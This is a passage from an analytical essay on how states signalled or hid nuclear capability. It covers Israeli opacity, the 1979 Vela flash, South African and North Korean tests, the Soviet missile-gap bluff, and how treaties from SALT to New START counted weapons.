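*Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) lists other evidence that supports the same conclusion: huge uranium purchases, air exercises that looked like practice for nuclear missions, and work on the Jericho ballistic missile. In June 1969 a CIA representative told a White House meeting that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

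### The understanding of 1969

Senior Pentagon officials wanted to hold back the Phantoms until Israel agreed to stop. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that doing nothing would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, supported some pressure but also thought the United States could tolerate the programme if it stayed secret. In a July 1969 draft quoted by Burr and Cohen (2014), Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

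Nixon declined to use the jets as leverage, and met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, alone on 26 September 1969. Historians have found no record of what they agreed. Cohen and Burr infer from both governments' later actions that Meir admitted Israel's nuclear capability and that Nixon accepted it as long as Israel kept it secret. This gave Israel a strong reason not to test, since a test would have broken its promise as Rabin had defined it and embarrassed its main arms supplier.

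The most detailed public evidence came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, who gave photographs and descriptions of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, which made it hard to dismiss his story as an invention. After that, Cohen writes, observers worldwide agreed that Israel had a small but advanced arsenal. Their estimates ranged from under 100 warheads to 300.

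### Whether opacity deterred anyone

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel even though its bomb was by then an open secret. Sceptics count this as a failure of deterrence. Defenders of opacity reply that the attackers were trying to recover land Israel had taken in 1967, not to destroy the country. Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal and at first stopped a few miles beyond it, which fits this argument. But Egypt also had a conventional reason to stop there, because its anti-aircraft missiles could not protect troops who went much further.

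The Gulf War of 1991 is just as hard to interpret. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical ones. Fear of Israeli nuclear retaliation may explain this, but so may American threats or doubts that the chemical warheads would work. The attacks do show that Iraq was willing to hit the cities of a country it believed had nuclear weapons.

In both wars, the attackers seem to have doubted that Israel would use the bomb over the Sinai or in reply to conventional missiles, as Waltz's account of limited stakes would predict. Doubts about whether the bomb was real did not cause either war. Kissinger took a different view of what Israel would do if its survival were threatened. History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons* quotes a warning to Nixon that the Israelis were "more likely than almost any other country" to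 use their nuclear weapons.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity*, Cohen argued in a 2010 book that opacity had given Israel deterrence without the political problems of disclosure, but had become obsolete. The evidence that Israel avoided those problems is stronger than the evidence that it deterred anyone, since there is no recorded attempt to destroy Israel that its bomb visibly stopped.

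### The flash of 22 September 1979

Israel may have tested a nuclear weapon after all. At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, an American satellite, Vela 6911, detected a double flash of light over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its expanding fireball is first transparent, then opaque, then transparent again. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first. According to *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019), Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, all caused by known nuclear tests.

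The CIA put the chance of a test at more than 90 per cent. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the agency, would have bet two to one. The White House then appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion.

The panel's main objection concerned the satellite's two light sensors, whose readings should keep a steady relation to each other when the source is far away. They did so during the first flash but not the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that glinted in the sun.

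Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, found it unlikely that debris from a collision had caused the signal. Solar panels covered most of the satellite, and the debris would mostly have flown out of the sensors' view. The two sensors' readings also diverged in confirmed explosions, though usually later than in the 1979 signal, from about a tenth of a second after the start. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with 12 earlier tests, but its plot cut off the data from each test where the divergence began.

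The other physical evidence is mixed. American planes found no fallout, though they took several days to set out, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm. Other satellites detected nothing, which cloud or their position could explain. But the US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession in the southern Indian Ocean. De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, add that some Australian sheep had iodine-131, a short-lived fission product, in their thyroids. The amounts would be consistent with grazing under the plume of a small test.

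Surviving officials and scientists still disagreed when they met in Washington in 2019. Richard Muller, who had served on the panel, put the chance of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets". De Geer answered that none of the satellites' hundred or so unexplained signals had been a true double pulse. A former weapons-laboratory analyst recalled a 1985 conversation in which Ruina said that the panel had also thought a meteoroid unlikely, and that its job was to look for any explanation other than a bomb. Muller disputed that this was the panel's view. If Ruina did see the job that way, the method was flawed, because when every explanation is improbable, the task is to find the least improbable one. An explanation with a one-in-a-hundred chance is still ten times as likely as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

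President Carter had reasons to welcome doubt about whether Israel had tested a bomb. Burr and Cohen (2016) explain in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that proof of an Israeli test would have called for sanctions on Israel six months after it signed the peace treaty with Egypt that Carter had brokered. That does not prove that anyone pressured the panel, and Muller and Garwin denied it. In private, Carter did not accept the panel's view. In February 1980 he wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb.

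South Africa was the first suspect because of its location. A December 1979 US intelligence study, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, also considered Israel, India, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and a joint test. Cohen and Burr, in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, report that John Despres, then the CIA's senior officer for proliferation, doubted that South Africa had enough enriched uranium. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thought it had the uranium but no complete bomb. That leaves Israel as the most likely tester, perhaps with South African ships or bases. The public evidence favours a test, but nobody has produced debris or an official confession, and the Navy's report was still secret at the time of the 2019 meeting.

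If Israel did test, its designers may have learned something, but the flash added little to deterrence. Other governments had accepted nine years earlier that Israel had the bomb, and Israel could not cite the flash as proof without admitting that it had broken the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests.

### South Africa's plan to reveal its bomb in stages

South Africa had been preparing a test of its own. Its engineers chose a gun-type uranium bomb similar to the one dropped on Hiroshima and drilled two shafts, each more than 700 feet deep, in the Kalahari Desert, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* says they planned a "cold" test for August 1977, with a core of depleted uranium that could not explode, and a real test for 1978. The Soviet Union found the site by satellite before testing could begin and told the United States.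 Under pressure from abroad, South Africa covered the shafts with concrete and left the site.

In 1978 South Africa's leaders approved a three-stage strategy. At first the government would neither admit nor deny having nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union or neighbouring states seriously threatened the country, it would secretly tell the United States and other allies about the bomb. If they still did not help, it would detonate one as a demonstration, according to The National Interest's *How South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons (And Then Gave Them Up)*. In the second stage, South African leaders hoped that Washington would intervene rather than watch them test or use a bomb, and that American involvement would then restrain the Soviet Union.

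The plan never went beyond its first stage. South Africa built six bombs, took them apart, and told the world about them only in 1993. *Does South Africa Have a Nuclear Bomb in Its Basement?* (Cobb, 1990), a paper by an American army major, described outsiders as still confused about the question.

It is hard to see whom these weapons could have deterred in the meantime. The Kalahari shafts had created plenty of suspicion, which has some deterrent value, but suspicion of an unfinished programme can also invite attack. Moscow allegedly considered bombing South Africa's uranium enrichment plant in 1976, and American officials reportedly rejected the idea. The private disclosure was meant to solve this by giving a few governments firm knowledge during a crisis. Nobody knows whether it would have worked. Washington might have helped, or it might have punished South Africa for blackmail, and a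 demonstration might have provoked the attack it was meant to prevent.

### What North Korea's six tests proved

North Korea, by contrast, announced its tests. The yields below, in kilotons, come from a 2018 study by Yao and colleagues, as given in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*.

| Date | Estimated yield | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.48 | It could cause a nuclear explosion, but a very weak one |
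| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | It had largely overcome the problems of 2006 |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | It could roughly match the Hiroshima bomb |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | Little that was new; the yield gave no support to its claim of a hydrogen bomb |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | It could repeat its results |
| 3 September 2017 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | It had a far more powerful weapon, possibly a hydrogen bomb |

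North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, nearly backfired. *What we know about North Korea's nuclear tests* (Physics Today, 2009) reports that North Korea had told China to expect 4 kilotons, but geologists soon estimated the yield at 0.5 to 0.8 kilotons, so outsiders judged the test a relative failure. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist at NORSAR, recalled in Asia Times that many people at the time had been dismissive about whether North Korea had the technology. A state that tests cannot control what others conclude, and a poor result can lower their opinion of its weapons.

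Estimates of the last test's yield vary widely because seismologists must allow for the depth of the bomb and the surrounding rock. UC Santa Cruz (2019) gives earlier published figures of 30 to 300 kilotons, an American intelligence estimate of 140, and a new range of 148 to 328. These differences matter much less to a government considering an attack on North Korea than to a weapons designer, since even 30 kilotons is about twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

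No underground test shows that a bomb will fit on a missile. Hours before the 2017 explosion, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting what they called a warhead for a long-range missile, but a photograph cannot show what is inside the casing. Observers could learn more from missile flights. On 29 November 2017, a Hwasong-15 climbed to about 4,500 kilometres and came down in the sea some 950 kilometres away. On a flatter path, it could probably reach anywhere in the mainland United States with a light enough payload. From 2022 to 2024, North Korea also flew larger missiles, as well as solid-fuel ones that crews can launch with less warning.

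All of these long-range flights followed steep paths. A warhead on a steep path passes through the thick lower air quickly, while one on a normal path to America would enter the atmosphere at a shallower angle and heat up for longer. The flights showed that the engines worked and the stages separated, but not that a warhead would survive a full-range re-entry, hit its target or explode.

A larger arsenal removes only some of this doubt. If each missile has a 20 per cent chance of launching properly, getting past American defences and reaching its target, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. But if there is also an even chance that the re-entry shield has a basic flaw, which every warhead would share, the overall chance falls to about 45 per cent, and no number of extra missiles could raise it above 50. North Korea could remove the doubt about the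 shield with a flight on a normal path, although an American government might mistake the missile for an attack. Even without such a test, a 45 per cent chance of losing a city is a strong reason not to attack.

North Korea's artillery also makes it hard to tell how much the tests added to deterrence. It has long been within range of Seoul, which gave the country's enemies a reason for caution before the first nuclear test in 2006. The nuclear tests and missile flights extended the danger to Japan and the United States.

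### What stood in for a test

South Africa's bombs were probably more reliable than Israel's first ones. South Africa built gun-type weapons, a design so simple that the first one ever made worked without a test, while Israel's first bombs were improvised, untested implosion devices. Yet far more governments believed that Israel had the bomb than believed that South Africa did.

The Dimona reactor accounts for part of the difference. Making plutonium is among the hardest steps towards a bomb, and even the scientists whom Israel deceived reported that the reactor could produce it. But North Korea also had a known reactor, and many outsiders still doubted its abilities in 2006. Israel had a strong scientific establishment and French help, so few people doubted that it could complete the remaining steps. A state with a weaker reputation has more need of a test.

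Fearon argues that other states discount a government's boasts. They did not discount Vanunu's leak in this way, because he was acting against the Israeli government's wishes and his abduction harmed Israel diplomatically. A state cannot easily arrange such evidence for itself, because other states would discount a leak that looked planned just as they would a boast.

These substitutes left much doubt, but a nuclear threat can deter despite it. In the inequality p × q × r × C > G, suppose the attacker's gain is 20, the chance of retaliation is 50 per cent and the attacker is certain to be identified. If the threatened harm is 1,000, an attacker should hold back as long as it sees more than a 4 per cent chance that the weapon is real and works. If the harm is only 100, that chance has to exceed 40 per cent. An untested nuclear bomb can easily pass the first threshold, but a weapon that does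 a tenth of the damage would need much better evidence that it is real and works.

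## The missile gap: a false count of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

American analysts had expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, but a decade later they overestimated the Soviet missile force. They predicted that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers, ready to carry nuclear warheads to the United States, when in fact it had four. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them to believe in it.

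### A number left over from the bombers

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik on 4 October. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

The journalist Fred Kaplan traced the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, and the next year's official estimate predicted 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers. The numbers ended only in 0 to 4, which meant that the factory was building bombers in batches of five rather than ten, as the Air Force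 had assumed. Bird and Bird reprint Kaplan's chapter and a CIA history of the episode in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

The estimate of 500 Soviet bombers was collapsing when the Soviet missile tests began. By Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". They could do this because the number came from a belief that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack, and from a calculation of how many weapons that would take, rather than from a real count.

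### Boasts and flight tests

In November 1957 Khrushchev told an American newspaper owner that the Soviet Union had "the absolute weapon". In February 1959 he announced the mass production of ICBMs, and he also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than what the Americans believed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

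Fearon's argument about incentives to misrepresent suggests that analysts should have discounted the Soviet claims. Yet a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact. One reason was the Soviet record on such claims. CIA's *Soviet Public Statements Bearing on Anti-Missile Defense* (1961), written by the staff who monitored Soviet broadcasts, said that earlier claims about new weapons had been premature or overstated but had always had some basis. The ICBM claim also had some basis, since the missile existed and flew well.

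The Soviet test flights were a reason to doubt the missile gap. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs, and then it paused. A panel of American missile experts expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by mid-1959, but when the panel met that August the total was 25. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. Most of the later flights succeeded, however, so analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model, a decision that flight tests could not reveal.

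### Four years of estimates

The main forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which state U.S. intelligence agencies' joint view and record any dissent. NIE 11-8-59, approved in February 1960, projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961. The table shows how the figures for mid-1961 changed.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
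|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the range |
| August 1960 | No agreed figure | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The services' budgets help explain why their estimates differed. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, most of which would belong to the Air Force. The Army had no long-range nuclear missiles to pay for. Kaplan notes that officials therefore did not take the low Army and Navy estimates very seriously, although these turned out to be the most accurate.

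By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, says this contradicted the official estimate issued two months earlier. At the CIA, Roland Inlow estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left some trace.

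The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and nobody could rule out missiles in the rest. The estimators had no firm evidence that missiles had been deployed, but decided this did not prove there were none. In a February 1961 note, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, called the evidence "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the missile was too dangerous to leave them out.

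Politics made this uncertainty harder to tolerate. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Eisenhower administration had let the country fall behind. Eisenhower could not publish the best evidence against this claim without revealing how the United States had obtained it. At the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados pointed out that the Soviet Union had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the estimates. Khrushchev could therefore learn how well his bluff was working.

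### How the Americans corrected the count

The first Soviet ICBM, which Western analysts called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds. It burned very cold propellants that crews could not leave in its tanks for long, so every launch site needed a lot of equipment. These drawbacks made the missile poorly suited to large-scale deployment and easy to see from above.

Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first usable film in August 1960. That flight yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were much less sharp than a U-2's, but the launch sites were large. Analysts also knew what to look for, because U-2s had photographed the Tyuratam range in 1957 and the Soviet Union built its operational sites to a very similar layout. In June and July 1961, satellite photographs revealed two ICBM complexes and showed that many other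 suspected places had none.

Other evidence explained why there were so few missiles. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at the Tyuratam test range and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. American analysts gradually worked out what had happened from intercepted information, unusual flights to the range and reports from agents, and realised that a second generation of ICBMs was on the way. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, called the missile gap a hoax. He said that the ICBM force hardly existed yet, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone would not have settled the question, and the June estimate still allowed for as many as 100 launchers.

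NIE 11-8/1-61, dated 21 September 1961, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The declassified text, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, includes a caution about coverage, which analysts claimed was good for "more than 50 percent" of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Censors removed seven lines just before that percentage, so the original may have included more detail.

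A rough calculation shows why seeing about half the likely areas was enough to abandon the earlier forecast. The estimate projected future forces at eight launchers to a complex, and it listed five confirmed or possible complexes, including ones still under construction. At that rate, 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of lying in the half that analysts could see, they should have found 12 or 13, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 1 in 500. For 140 launchers, the chance would be about 1 in 20. But the 50 launchers that the Air Force believed in would need only six or seven complexes, so finding five or fewer would not be surprising.

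The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union did not deliberately build in the unseen half, and that analysts recognised every complex they saw. They had not suspected two of the five beforehand, so their judgement of the most likely areas was imperfect. Still, partial coverage could rule out a force of hundreds of missiles well before it could settle the argument with the Air Force. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, a satellite flight late in 1961 provided the first proof that no ICBMs filled the unexplored parts of Siberia.

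The September estimate's forecast was also much more accurate. It projected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91. The Air Force had projected about 250.

### Telling Moscow

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that officials had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters the same. This embarrassed the White House, because Kennedy had just won an election after claiming the opposite, but the story soon faded.

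By autumn the administration had a stronger reason to speak, because Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers over their rights in Berlin and his threats carried more weight if people thought he had more missiles. On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave a speech, which Kennedy had read and approved, to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers among the American forces and said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He did not mention satellites. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*, a retelling of the day's news, reports that he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to take Kremlin boasts at face value.

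The speech was also meant for America's allies. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the administration wanted NATO members to build up their conventional forces, and that his talks with European defence ministers were easier after the speech.

Two days after the speech, possibly in reply, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, announced that his country had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight. The CIA monitors were more careful this time, noticing that nobody had announced a successful test and inferring that the system was probably not ready.

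### What the bluff bought

A missile threat had apparently worked for Moscow before. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet premier hinted at a missile attack on Britain, although no Soviet missile then deployed could reach England. The NSA analyst later heard from a British intelligence officer that two of the four bomber squadrons in the attack on Egypt were called home because of the threat. The story is second-hand, but it fits what Khrushchev hoped his boasts would achieve.

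Khrushchev's bluff achieved less over Berlin. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new settlement. NATO refused, and he let the deadline pass. The bluff may have been more useful for hiding Soviet weakness. The historian Timothy Naftali, on the same panel as Prados, described how Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers while his scientists developed better missiles. Khrushchev feared that the United States would take advantage if it knew how weak he was in the meantime.

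The United States responded by speeding up its Polaris submarine program and placing 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* counts the missile-gap myth among the causes of the European deployments. Kennedy also approved 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, after the Air Force had asked for several thousand and then 2,000. The bluff only partly explains this buildup, because American leaders knew the gap was a myth by the time they settled on 1,000. When Kennedy asked why the country needed so many if the Soviet Union had so few, the answer, in Naftali's account, was political. After the scare, nobody wanted to be responsible if a real gap opened a few years later, even though the count had been corrected.

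### Did exposure lead to Cuba?

Naftali believes that Gilpatric's speech set off the events that ended in the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet records show Khrushchev telling his colleagues that the Americans would now do what he had been doing, using military strength to frighten others into concessions. Khrushchev could have kept quiet until his new missiles were ready, but Naftali argues that he decided to put pressure on the United States around the world, since he could no longer frighten it with missiles he did not have. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in Washington seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately instead, although the Kennedys had a secret channel to him.

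The September estimate supports one part of this argument. It estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union was short of missiles that could reach America from Soviet soil, but it had plenty that could reach America from Cuba.

That makes the real imbalance a plausible motive, but it does not show that the speech was decisive. Khrushchev had always known that he was behind. He had already learned that the Americans were finding out, from McNamara's remarks and from a newspaper column that leaked the new estimate in September. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and resented the Jupiters in Turkey. If the myth helped to put those Jupiters there, it may have contributed to the crisis through that deployment, whatever the effect of its collapse. The speech probably made Khrushchev's position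 more humiliating and more urgent, which is a weaker claim than Naftali's.

### The wrong kind of exaggeration

Waltz imagined a small state that would use dummy weapons only to protect its real ones. Khrushchev instead encouraged Americans to believe that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. This looked to Americans like preparation for a first strike, and they armed against it. Khrushchev had alarmed them as much as a far stronger power would have, but he lacked the forces to withstand their response.

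Khrushchev may not have needed the extra missiles for deterrence. Even after correcting its estimate, US intelligence called the small Soviet ICBM force "a grave threat to a number of US urban areas", and Soviet bombers and submarines could also reach America. On Waltz's reasoning, that was enough to deter an attack. But Khrushchev could not force the West out of Berlin without looking stronger than he was.

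The correction embarrassed Khrushchev, and Washington learned from it that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs and where some of them were. It came at a bad time for Moscow, during a confrontation over Berlin and before the second generation of missiles was ready. Khrushchev could not control when a satellite would first return its film or when one of his own colonels would start passing secrets. If the Americans had obtained their first good count in mid-1963, they would have found 91 launchers, and he would have had much less to hide.

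## Counting weapons by treaty, from SALT to the end of New START

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year agreement to stop building more land-based ICBM launchers. It also capped submarine missile tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side agreed to let the other count its launchers, but only by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors.

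Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) protected these sensors by barring each side from interfering with the other's or deliberately hiding things from them. The agreement depended on satellites, though it does not use the word.

The ban on hiding weapons did not require either side to change how it already built them, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could go on doing so. This gap worried the American delegation, which told the Soviet side it was particularly concerned about submarines at their berths or being fitted out.

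The agreement limited launchers, not the weapons they fired. Satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, but not a spare missile in a warehouse or a warhead under a nose cone. The US Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed the choice of launchers partly to what the two sides could monitor. Limiting launchers also made some military sense, because a missile without a launcher is of little use in the first hours of a war.

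### SALT II and the problem of multiple warheads

By the 1970s, both countries had missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to send warheads to several separate targets. Counting launchers was now a much less reliable way to estimate how many targets a force could hit, and satellites could not detect which kind of missile was in a closed silo.

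SALT II, signed in June 1979, dealt with this through counting rules, which assign a number of weapons to each visible object. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* capped each side at 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, with the limit set to fall later to 2,250. At most 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The same rule applied to launchers. The two governments also agreed to count every silo around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile areas, as a MIRV launcher.

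Such rules can badly overstate a force. SALT II barred each side from deploying a missile with more warheads than its type had carried in flight tests. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven warheads but never carried more than three in service. The United States had 550 launchers for it, so counting seven per missile would have given 3,850 warheads when the true maximum was 1,650. The negotiators added a promise that the Minuteman III would carry no more than three. The Soviets could use radar to check this during flight tests, but they could not use satellites to check how many warheads a missile carried in its silo.

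Because so much depended on tests, the treaty regulated them closely. A missile with MIRVs releases them from a small platform that turns to aim each one. A state could rehearse ten releases while releasing only six warheads, so the treaty counted every such manoeuvre, whether or not the platform released anything. During a test, a missile also radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers, and the other side can listen in to estimate the missile's weight and performance. The treaty let each side encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. The two sides could still dispute whether encryption had broken this rule, because it is hard to show that data you cannot read was needed for verification.

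Some rules required physical changes to the weapons. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft built on the Bison, the bomber that American attachés had counted over Moscow in 1955. It promised to make the tankers visibly different from the bombers to show that they could not act as bombers.

The two governments also exchanged figures, agreeing that in November 1978 the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers and the United States 1,054. The US Senate did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries observed it until 1986 (Morić and Korda, 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*).

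### From attributed warheads to counted ones

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, added regular data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the two sides still gathered most of their information by national technical means and used the new measures to confirm it. START also limited warheads directly, but it attributed a fixed number to each type of missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* contrasts this with New START, signed in 2010, under which the two sides counted the warheads each missile actually carried.

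| Treaty | Main limits for each side | How it counted warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | No new ICBM launchers; a cap on submarine tubes | It did not |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 launchers and bombers, then 2,250 | No total, but a lower cap on launchers for missiles of any type tested with MIRVs |
| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each type |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 2,200 "operationally deployed" warheads | It left the term undefined |
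| New START (2010) | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | The actual number on each missile, and one for each bomber |

New START's third limit stopped either country from keeping hundreds of empty launchers ready to fill. Under the treaty, each side gave the other a database of its forces, which included their numbers, types and base coordinates, and reported any changes.

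Each side could then make 18 visits a year to check samples of this data. In a Type One inspection, a team went to a base for missiles, submarines or bombers. The hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles each missile there carried. (A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead on its way down.) The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front, with covers over the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, so that the inspectors could count the shapes. Type Two inspections dealt with weapons in storage, weapons declared converted or destroyed, and former bases. The negotiators had agreed on details as small as the "two rolls of adhesive tape" that inspectors could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

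A few random checks can discourage a good deal of cheating. Suppose a state secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors opened ten missiles at random each year. Their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, in the first year, and about 88 per cent over two years. This assumes the state could not remove the extra warheads after learning which base the inspectors had chosen and before they opened the missile.

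### A bomber that counts as one

New START counted warheads on bombers much less accurately than warheads on missiles. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead no matter how many weapons it could carry, although SALT II had allowed up to 20 cruise missiles on a B-52.

If the United States had 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers, each counted as one warhead, it would be exactly at the treaty limit of 1,550. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers. If all 800 were loaded, the force would have 2,290 weapons, about 48 percent more than the treaty count.

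On an ordinary day, though, the rule overcounted. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage, so a literal count of weapons on board would have been zero. Counting one per bomber was a compromise between zero and twenty. Undercounting what bombers could carry was tolerable partly because they take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise attack. It was also tolerable because both sides knew about the undercount, and either could count the other's bombers and work out how many weapons they might carry.

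### Suspension and expiry

New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States then withheld its own.

The State Department continued to assess Russian compliance without inspections. It reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this judgement rested on national technical means. American intelligence could therefore still estimate Russian warhead numbers fairly narrowly a year or more after the data stopped, but it could not determine whether Russia had broken the limit, which inspections are meant to establish. The estimate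 probably also drew on knowledge from a decade of earlier inspections, which will become less reliable over time.

New START allowed only one extension, which Presidents Putin and Biden used in 2021. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. Six months later, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China and that no talks were under way.

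### What satellites can still count

Analysts can still count launchers from satellite images with fair confidence. Morić and Korda think large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to hide, and that optical and radar satellites can track bombers at air bases, submarines in port and mobile launchers in their garrisons. Radar works through cloud and at night.

Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside them. The United States has 400 ICBMs in silos, each with one warhead, and about half could carry three. Adding those warheads would raise the total from 400 to 800, but satellite images would show the same 400 silos. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to them, and that Russia could add about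 400 to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, including on bombers, each deployed force could nearly double.

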